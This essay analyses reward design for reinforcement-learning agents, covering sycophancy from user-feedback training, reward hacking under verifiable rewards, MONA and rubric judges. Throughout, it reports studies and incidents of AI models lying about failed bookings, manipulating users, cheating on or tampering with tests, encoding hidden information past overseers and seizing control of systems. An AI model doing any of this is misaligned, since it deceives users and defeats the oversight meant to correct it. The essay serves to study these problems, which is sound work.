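In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what reward function a general learning agent would have. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton replied. In chess the reward is for winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with getting nuts. For animals in general, he said, the reward is for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better, a form of curiosity.

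This accurately describes reinforcement learning, since the same algorithm can learn either to win or to lose at Reversi. But Sutton gives reward a larger role elsewhere in the interview. He criticizes language models for having no goal and therefore no sense of better or worse, and says that in reinforcement learning the right thing to do is whatever gets the agent reward. If that is the only standard, an agent with a badly chosen reward does the right thing when it exploits a loophole, and the designer needs some other standard to call the reward a mistake.

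Patel later suggested giving AI systems good values, much as parents try to do with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on, but he accepted the comparison with teaching children general principles. He added that changes to society should be voluntary.

The user in the fitness example has to decide how much sleep to give up for more exercise, even if no one else has to agree on universal values. Sutton's principle that change should be voluntary would rule out forced exercise, but a designer would still have to express the principle in terms of something the reward function can detect. If the reward function only checked whether the user had clicked "I agree", an agent could pass by threatening the user into clicking.

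### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue this approach. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that Silver was founding a company called Ineffable Intelligence. By September, the company had added six more people with the title of cofounder, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026).

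*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describes the planned system as a "superlearner". It is meant to discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual breakthroughs. It will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it", without training on human text or imitating people.

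Leaving out human text makes the choice of reward more important. A language model can guess that few people want to live on four hours of sleep, because it has learned from what people write. A superlearner would not know this at first. It could discover through experience that people complain when they are tired, but as Byrnes argues, learning what people want doesn't make an agent want it for them. The agent would use its knowledge of the complaints to earn whatever reward its designers had chosen. The builders of its world would also have to decide which consequences to reward there, and whether a goal learned there would still be good outside it.

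Sutton is working on an agent design called Oak. According to The Decoder, the agent creates abstractions from its experience and keeps those that help it plan and solve problems. It then uses these to build more abstract ones, and can continue as long as it has enough computing power. Sutton thinks this could eventually lead to superintelligence, but it first requires algorithms that can keep learning without forgetting what they already know.

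In Oak, an abstraction is useful if it helps with the agent's problems, which depend on the reward. An agent rewarded for pebbles might form a detailed concept of a beach, with separate categories for tides and types of stone, while one rewarded for its user's health might treat the same beach as a good place for a walk.

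## Letting user feedback adjust the reward

Someone has to decide how many steps an hour of sleep is worth, and Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's reactions could guide that choice. In their second design, users report how satisfied they are while the agent learns, and the system uses these reports to fine-tune the network that computes the reward. It then optimizes user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals at the lower level.

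### How the two levels work

Silver and Sutton describe the idea in a paragraph and give no algorithm. One way to write it out is:

1. The user states a goal, such as getting fitter, and the network picks a first reward function built from signals like steps and sleep.
2. The agent learns to maximize that reward.
3. The user reports how satisfied they are.
4. An outer process changes the reward function in the direction it expects to raise satisfaction, and the agent goes back to step 2.

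Suppose the only adjustable number is the weight w. Let π(w) be the policy the agent learns with that weight, and S(π(w)) the satisfaction the user reports with that policy. The outer process searches for the w that maximizes S(π(w)). This is the reward design problem of Singh and colleagues, with the user's satisfaction as the criterion for choosing the reward.

In the fitness example, the reward was the number of steps in thousands plus w times the hours of sleep. If w starts at 1, the agent picks plan C, with 30 thousand steps and four hours of sleep. The exhausted user reports a satisfaction of 2 out of 10, so the outer process raises w to 6. Plan A, with 8 thousand steps and eight hours of sleep, now scores 56 and plan C scores 54, so the agent switches to plan A and the user reports an 8. The user never had to specify how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. Silver and Sutton hope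 that a small amount of human data like this can support a large amount of autonomous learning.

Adjusting w alone can't help a user who would be happiest with plan B, which has 20 thousand steps and five hours of sleep. Plan B beats plan A only when w is below 4, and it beats plan C only when w is above 10, so no value of w makes it the best of the three. The outer process would also have to change the shape of the formula. If steps counted only up to 20 thousand, plan B would be best for any w between 0 and 4.

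### Silver's reply about paperclips

Silver defended the approach on Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025, in a passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He discussed the well-known thought experiment in which a system told to make as many paperclips as possible covers the world with them. If the system's overall goal were instead to support human well-being, and it learned from people's signals of happiness and distress, Silver argued, it would change the combination of signals it optimizes and stop once the paperclips distressed people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

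If user feedback can adjust the reward, nobody has to foresee the problem with paperclips. The researchers who rewarded cars for driving at a target speed could have learned from annoyed passengers that the cars waited at green lights. But this only works if people notice the harm while it can still be undone and the outer process has a better reward function to switch to.

### A plan that wins at every weight

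Byrnes's example of attaching a step tracker to a paint shaker shows what happens when there is no better reward function to switch to. Suppose this plan, plan D, records 40,000 steps while the user gets eight hours of sleep and no exercise.

| Plan | Steps recorded (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Reward | Plan D's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 + 8w | 32 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 20 + 5w | 20 + 3w |
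| C | 30 | 4 | 30 + 4w | 10 + 4w |
| D | 40 | 8 | 40 + 8w | |

Plan D's lead is positive for every w of zero or more, so the agent will keep choosing it even if the outer process adjusts w within that range every time the user complains. Giving steps their own adjustable weight doesn't help. Any positive weight still favours plan D, a weight of zero removes the reason to walk, and a negative weight makes walking worse than staying in bed.

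Byrnes also makes a general version of this objection. He imagines a user with two buttons, "good" and "bad", and a small learning system that uses the button presses to set the weights on 100 inputs, such as body mass index, company profits and Facebook likes. If every possible setting leads to dangerous behaviour, a better method of choosing between them doesn't help. Byrnes calls the set of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He admits that he may have misread the proposal, which is vague.

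The objection depends on the claim that every setting is bad. If the agent can't get hold of the step counter, it can't carry out plan D, and the user's feedback is useful, as it was when w rose from 1 to 6. Byrnes supports the claim with examples of what a very capable agent could do, but he doesn't prove it for every reward function in the family.

### What would train a better reward function?

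A defender could reply that the network could do more than add up signals. It could flag 40 thousand steps at a sleeping heart rate as impossible. If it subtracted 50 whenever the step count and heart rate were inconsistent, plan D would earn 8w − 10, which is less than plan A earns at every w.

Under the proposal, the network would learn that penalty from the user's satisfaction. This works if the user finds the step counter attached to a machine and complains. But the user is unlikely to notice if the agent adds 2,000 steps to every real walk. The user may even be happier with the inflated count, and training on satisfaction would then teach the network to reward the tampering.

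Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave a similar example in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). A user asks a model to book a table at a full restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up.

Designers could instead train the network on examples of tampering, but they would have to think of each trick first. Or they could ask another AI system to look for misconduct. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried something close to this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. The model learned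 to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

Williams and colleagues then had other language models filter out problematic conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Mixing in standard safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

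Dragan expects that a model intelligent enough to hack a restaurant would know that people disapprove. She worries that developers don't have a reliable way to turn this knowledge into the target of training. She thinks asking the model is promising, but she showed one that rejected a fake form of happiness when asked to explain its answer and accepted it when asked only for yes or no.

Byrnes argues that a learned reward function changes the form of specification gaming but does not remove it. He offers to find the loophole in any design that specifies its training data and objective. This offer does not prove that every such design has a loophole. A detector would not have to be perfect if it caught every trick the agent could find, but it would have to improve as the agent improved.

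### Satisfaction is also a measured signal

Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that the two levels can also be seen as a single overall reward, human feedback, which the agent maximizes by means of the reward built from steps and sleep. Byrnes doubts that this is quite the same as the two-level design, and the two versions do give the agent different reasons to interfere.

An agent that cares only about its current reward function has a reason to block new data, as Everitt and Hutter pointed out. Suppose w is 1 and there is no plan D, so the agent follows plan C, which earns 34 a day. If the user complains, w will rise to 6 and the agent will switch to plan A, which earns only 16 a day by the current function, 18 less than plan C.

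If the user's rating is the agent's overall reward, the agent no longer has a reason to protect the old value of w, but it gains from anything that raises the rating. Byrnes points out that it could force people to give positive feedback, or alter them so that they show fewer signs of distress. Dewey's objection to agents that pursue reward itself then applies to agents that pursue the user's approval.

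Less dramatic influence is already possible. In another task that Williams and colleagues designed, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. When only 2 percent of users rewarded such replies, it learned to recognize those users from clues about their character and behaved properly with the rest. The harm would barely show in an average satisfaction score. The simulated users were language models whose descriptions gave them gullible or independent personalities, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem would be with real people.

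Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message in a romance. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in user feedback, conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline.

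Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given when the draft appeared could not have reflected that regret. Sharma and colleagues also offer another possible reading, that many people may like to defer to somebody else. A designer who uses satisfaction as the top-level goal still has to decide when to ask for it, and whether a later regret should cancel an earlier thumbs-up.

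### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o trained partly with a new reward signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and that the signals and their relative weights shape the models' behaviour.

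The new model was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings alone contributed.

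Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating that had become a training reward. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would probably have done well in it. The testers' unease was more useful because they were judging the answers against OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

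The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases.

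An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might catch some of the regret that an immediate rating misses. But OpenAI is still choosing which kind of satisfaction counts, for a product that 500 million people were using each week.

### Measuring the effect of approval

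Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the effects of such training in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. As a sign of approval, they used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They trained a network to predict which replies would receive hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

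| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | none (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The smaller of the two gains in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent, but the larger is clear.

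The rise in "bye" was a form of reward hacking. People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

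Han and colleagues found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the problem, and they judged that 0.1 struck a healthy balance. In Silver and Sutton's terms, the researchers carried out the outer process themselves. They needed the helpfulness score, the safety score and their own reading of the replies, because they would have chosen 0.3 if they had gone by hearts alone. They also warn that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to model, which is a difficulty for OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction.

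Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Their idealized version of training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The response's reward is r, and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses.

Suppose a user states something false, and the original model agrees 20 percent of the time and corrects the user otherwise. If the reward is 1 higher for agreeing than for correcting, training with β = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40 percent, and with β = 2 to 65 percent. If the reward is 1 higher for correcting, training with β = 1 lowers the rate to about 8 percent. The same training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which response the reward favours.

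Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour the wrong response. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others.

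Shapira and colleagues also derived the smallest correction that prevents the increase, which is a penalty for agreeing with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 1 brings the rate back to 20 percent. But applying the penalty requires detecting both that the claim is false and that the response endorses it. They acknowledge that any practical detector of agreement will make mistakes, and that a model trained against it may learn to exploit them. A network meant to detect fake steps would have the same weakness.

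People do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI responses. In the collection with the largest effect, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5 percent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 percent. In the collection with the smallest effect, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when the user was right.

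The results also depended on whom the researchers asked and how they asked. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favoured agreement by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators in a five-country project on diverse values favoured disagreement by 2.3 points. A company that lets feedback adjust the reward is therefore also choosing whom to ask and what to ask them.

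Someone still has to choose what to reward when an AI judge replaces users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values drawn at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

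### Correction during use

The GPT-4o episode partly supports Silver's argument about paperclips. OpenAI released a model with a badly balanced reward, people noticed what was wrong, and the company began to withdraw it four days after the release started. Nobody needed to write a perfect reward function in advance. Meta's researchers likewise found the problem with "bye" by testing the chatbot and reading its replies.

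Dragan explains when this kind of correction should work. A system that mistakenly thinks people want what it is doing has no reason to hide it, so people get many chances to correct it. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was visible to any user. A system that knows people would object, and pursues its goal anyway, has a reason to hide its actions and keep people from stopping it.

Byrnes agrees that correction works today. He suggests a strong version of it, in which a company could wait and check the results before giving a reward. He imagines a person with a reward button, and an option to undo the training if the person later regrets pressing the button.

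Byrnes compares controlling the reward button to controlling the supply of an addictive drug, where the agent cooperates because it has no other way to get the next dose. Once it can seize the button or threaten the person holding it, it no longer has that reason to cooperate. Locking the button in a guarded underground bunker would only delay this. Until then, the agent's good behaviour would be weak evidence of how it will behave later. Developers might see a warning in clumsy early attempts at deception, but Byrnes expects them to train away the visible signs and believe they have solved the problem.

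An agent corrected many times while it is weak might come to value honest work for its own sake, but Byrnes replies that early lessons needn't last in a good learner. For example, a chess program learns that losing its queen is bad, and later learns to sacrifice the queen when that wins the game.

But Byrnes's own essay notes that many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though taking it would feel rewarding. Similarly, an agent that had come to value honesty might decline to find out what seizing the button is like. Byrnes treats such cases as goal misgeneralisation, which would help here. Silver and Sutton don't explain how training would make the agent value honesty before it could resist correction.

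## Rewards checked by a program: proofs, answers and tests

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that looked like a blunder, now known as Move 37. In David Silver's account, which Dharna and colleagues reproduce, players learn to place this kind of stone on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo placed it on the fifth, and some people thought the operator had made a mistake. An expert rating moves in advance would have given it a low rating. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because its reward came from a program that applies the rules of Go to the finished game.

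Developers now train language models in mathematics and coding with the same kind of reward, called a *verifiable reward*. Flattery, which helped GPT-4o earn approval, has no effect on a program that checks a proof. But someone still has to choose the check, and passing it is much closer to the goal for proofs than for software.

### How the training works

A typical method has four steps:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts.
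2. A program checks each attempt and gives it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below it. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that the useful tasks are those a model solves only some of the time.

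The model must therefore be able to succeed occasionally before this training starts. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes guesses that a model might get a difficult proof right 0.1 percent of the time after learning from text, 1 percent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 percent after training with verifiable rewards. At 1 percent, eight attempts have about an 8 percent chance of including a success. An untrained network would practically never produce one. Byrnes concludes that training with verifiable rewards mostly favours some behaviours the model has already learned from text over others.

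### Proofs

A formal proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a precise language and checks that each step follows from accepted axioms and earlier steps. A developer can use it during training by giving the model a reward of 1 for every proof the checker accepts. A mathematician can also use it afterwards to confirm a proof the model has found, which makes people more confident in the result but has no effect on what the model learned.

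For a given theorem, passing the check is almost the same as achieving the goal, because any valid proof shows that the statement is true, however strange the proof is. But the checker might have a bug, accept a placeholder for a missing step, or let the model add an axiom that assumes the conclusion. The designer can close these loopholes without knowing anything about the theorem.

The checker can't determine whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody leaves out "greater than 2", the statement becomes false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes, and a model could earn its reward by disproving it in one line. A faulty assumption can also make a statement trivially true. Any claim about "every even prime greater than 2" has an easy proof because there are no such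 numbers. A person has to check the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

The designer must also choose which statements the model is rewarded for proving. If the model can choose them itself, proving that 2 + 2 = 4 earns the same reward of 1 as proving a famous conjecture and takes far less work. Rewarding important or illuminating theorems would require a measure of importance or insight, which a proof checker doesn't provide.

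### Answers

Many mathematics problems come with a known final answer but no formal proof. The checker compares the model's answer with the known one and ignores the reasoning. On a question with four options, random guessing gets an average reward of 0.25, so a model that reasons its way to the right answer 20 percent of the time would get more reward by guessing. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing gets an average of 0.001. The checker can also reject a correct answer, for example if the known answer is written as "0.5" and the model writes "1/2".

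A model may also look for the answer key, and a checker that only compares answers would give full marks to an answer found this way. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a test that Anthropic gave to its model Claude Opus 4.6 with internet access. In some runs the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to find and decode the answers. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

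### Tests

Software tests run a program on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the tests use ten lists. A program that has stored the ten correct outputs passes every test but fails on almost every other list. A model may also be able to alter the tests.

Tests can also reject good programs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team builds coding tasks from real repairs to public software. The team restores the software to its state before the repair and requires the tests to fail on that version and pass on the repaired one. The tests therefore detect the repair, but they may not match the written task. Some checked an unrelated feature or required a typo in the output. Such faults were much more common among tasks that a Qwen model never solved, so a task that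 looks hard may instead have faulty tests.

The team also found that about 60 percent of all its model's attempts succeeded. The success rate was 72 percent when the model retrieved a ready-made solution and 41 percent when it tampered with the evaluation software, though it may have tampered more often when it was already stuck. Training reinforces whatever passes, so a shortcut that works more often is more likely to become common.

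The Qwen Team then filtered out faulty tasks and monitored how the model reached its solutions. Across three versions of a coding benchmark, the rate of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the rate solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. If both figures are shares of the same tasks, the total fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so a developer who looked only at the total would have preferred the version with more cheating.

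### What else a model learns by cheating

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on coding tasks can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Jose and Stastny (2026) explain in *Shallow Beliefs* that the researchers told a model about possible hacks, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments where those hacks worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also reasoned about harmful goals, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

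Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about shortcuts that would pass. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end. They then averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop its company from introducing a system to monitor it, and whether it would frame a colleague to gain a larger role. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

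Adding a few sentences to the training instructions, a method called *inoculation prompting*, prevented most of this. The added text stated that passing the tests was the model's only goal and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour score was close to that of models that hadn't learned to cheat. The tests gave rewards in the same way with and without the added text, so the reward function alone didn't determine what the model learned from being rewarded.

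The effect is not fully reliable. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. They also tried to instil the same idea beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

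### How often current models cheat

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight recent models from five companies on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Each model tried each problem five times, for 360 runs in all. A run counted as reward hacking if the model stored an answer instead of computing it or changed the test files. Gomez then repeated the runs with different instructions and tools:

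| What the model was given | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| A tool for reporting faults | 15.0% |
| A written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

On nine other problems with sound tests, the models almost never cheated. They seem to have cheated mainly when they couldn't pass honestly, and many stopped once they had an approved way to report the fault. The share of problems they solved correctly stayed about the same. With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models never cheated, and Google's two Gemini models accounted for the remaining cases.

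The 23.6 percent overstates how often a typical model cheats, because Gomez left out six models whose rates in a first screening were too low to be worth testing further. Other studies report very different rates. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judges classed 57.1 percent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking, and instructions that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from 0 percent for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against combining such results, because the studies' tasks and definitions of cheating differ. But it notes that DeepSeek-V3, from which R1-Zero was made by reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6 percent on Thaman's benchmark. This suggests that the training encouraged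 cheating, though the comparison covers only one model family.

The same model can also appear to cheat in one study but not in another. Gui gave nine models 20 hard coding tasks in a sealed environment that contained no leaked answers. Nearly all of them searched for leaked answers anyway, with Claude Opus 4.8 the exception. Gui thinks the others had learned to do this in training environments that did leak answers, although the study didn't examine their training, and infers that the developers of Opus 4.8 have fixed the problem. But Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark, which found that the model had retrieved a known solution in 63 percent of its successful attempts.

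Cheating can make a model's abilities hard to measure. The evaluation organization METR (2026) estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

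### Approving each step: MONA

Some hacks take several steps, and the first may look harmless. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The first step earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the difficult cases. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them.

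Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for writing either easy or thorough tests, and its code then gets 1 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds up the rewards, so easy tests lead to a total of 2 and thorough ones to 1.6. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each step only on its own reward. Both kinds of test then get 1, so the model has no reason to make the next step easier for itself.

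An agent that ignores later rewards needs another way to learn to plan. In MONA, an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be, without seeing its results, and adds that judgement to the step's reward. If the overseer adds 0.2 for thorough tests, the agent will learn to write them.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three tasks:

- *Writing tests and code.* The MONA model earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
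- *Loan applications.* A model summarized an application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
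- *Boxes and a camera.* An agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the run ended when a camera saw the box fall. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one.

In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, which turned it into a reward. The model still didn't mention nationality in its summaries, but encoded it in their wording. The researchers think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model starts with habits, and reversing the sign of a reward may not change them.

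MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as storing the expected outputs in the code. The agent may also learn to mislead the overseer, and the method fails if approval depends on real outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a second, fixed model, the loan model learned to hide nationality in a way that influenced those decisions.

This limits the agent to learning long-term plans that an overseer can appreciate in advance. AlphaGo would have had great difficulty learning Move 37 this way, since the best human players thought it was a mistake. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from results to avoid this limit, whereas Farquhar and colleagues accept it because people can't foresee every bad plan either. How much the limit matters depends on the task. In Go, the score is exactly what the players care about, so a winning move is good even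 if it baffles people. Profit is a less reliable reward because an agent may earn it through fraud, using a plan that people don't understand.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because people can still detect and correct most of these systems' hacks. A designer can also compromise by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. In the camera task, a longer horizon made up for the overseer's poor judgement but also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

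### Rewards from written principles

Many goals, such as an attractive web page or an honest answer, can't be checked with a simple test. A developer can instead write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a language model score each attempt against it. The score serves as the reward. A *constitution* works similarly but contains broader principles, such as honesty or avoiding harm.

The Qwen Team grades web pages with rubrics that cover function, appearance, layout and ease of use. When judges only read the code, models could raise their scores by writing longer code, so the team built a judge that opens the page in a browser and tries it out.

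As with steps and sleep, someone has to weigh the criteria against each other, and if the rubric leaves out the weights, the judge chooses them.

The judge may also reward something that nobody wrote down. Rogero describes how OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so ChatGPT learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train later models, which strengthened the habit.

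### Code or natural language?

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that future AI systems may follow their instructions literally, with disastrous results, because programmers write reward functions "in code, not in natural language". He means a type of AI that nobody has built yet, which would learn its goals through reinforcement learning rather than by imitating human text. The obvious reply is that programmers can now write "be honest and don't harm anyone" and have a language model apply it.

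Byrnes considers a version of this reply in which the reward comes from a network trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. He accepts that such rewards work for today's language models, but thinks this is because developers also penalize the model for moving too far from what it learned from text. If they optimize harder for the reward, the model produces bizarre outputs that the network mistakenly scores highly, such as "bean" repeated over and over.

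Shapira and colleagues' formula multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, so the strength of training, β, matters. Suppose ordinary answers get a reward of 1, and a nonsense answer with a probability of one in a billion gets 10 by mistake. With β = 1, the nonsense appears only about once in 120,000 answers. With β = 3 and the same judge and principles, it makes up 99.8 percent of answers.

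Nonsense does little harm and makes the model less useful. Byrnes expects a more powerful kind of reinforcement learning to find competent ways of earning a mistaken reward. That kind would also need strong training, because it would start without human habits.

Byrnes's claim is too strong if it means that a reward can't depend on a text in plain English, since rewards already do. His worry about literal interpretation also applies less to a judge that understands what people usually mean by "honest". But the model is trained on the judge's score, which can depart from the principles, as it did with the goblins. Whether written principles can guide a much more capable system depends on whether the judge stays accurate while that system searches for the judge's mistakes. Better judges would help, but nobody has shown how good they would need to be. Byrnes prefers a reward function that looks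 like readable code, though he doesn't know what the code should be.

### Do companies have to solve this anyway?

Some people, including the commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay, expect companies to solve reward hacking for commercial reasons, because customers don't want programs that only appear to work. The Qwen Team's results support this view, because the model solved more tasks legitimately once the team had suppressed the cheating. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the software company noze, reports that OpenAI built a test of whether a model oversteps its limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

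GPT-5.6 Sol was released with the highest cheating rate METR had recorded, so a company can sell a capable model without first solving reward hacking. Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. It is unclear whether better models cheat more often, and Rogero found studies supporting both answers.

Companies also have the strongest commercial incentive to fix failures that somebody notices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If later models show much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

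Rogero recounts that when an internal software system crashed in July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its models had been exploiting it for more than two months, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI revoked their access, repaired the faults they had used and continued training. Within days the models were communicating through the same system again, and soon afterwards they attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on their tests.

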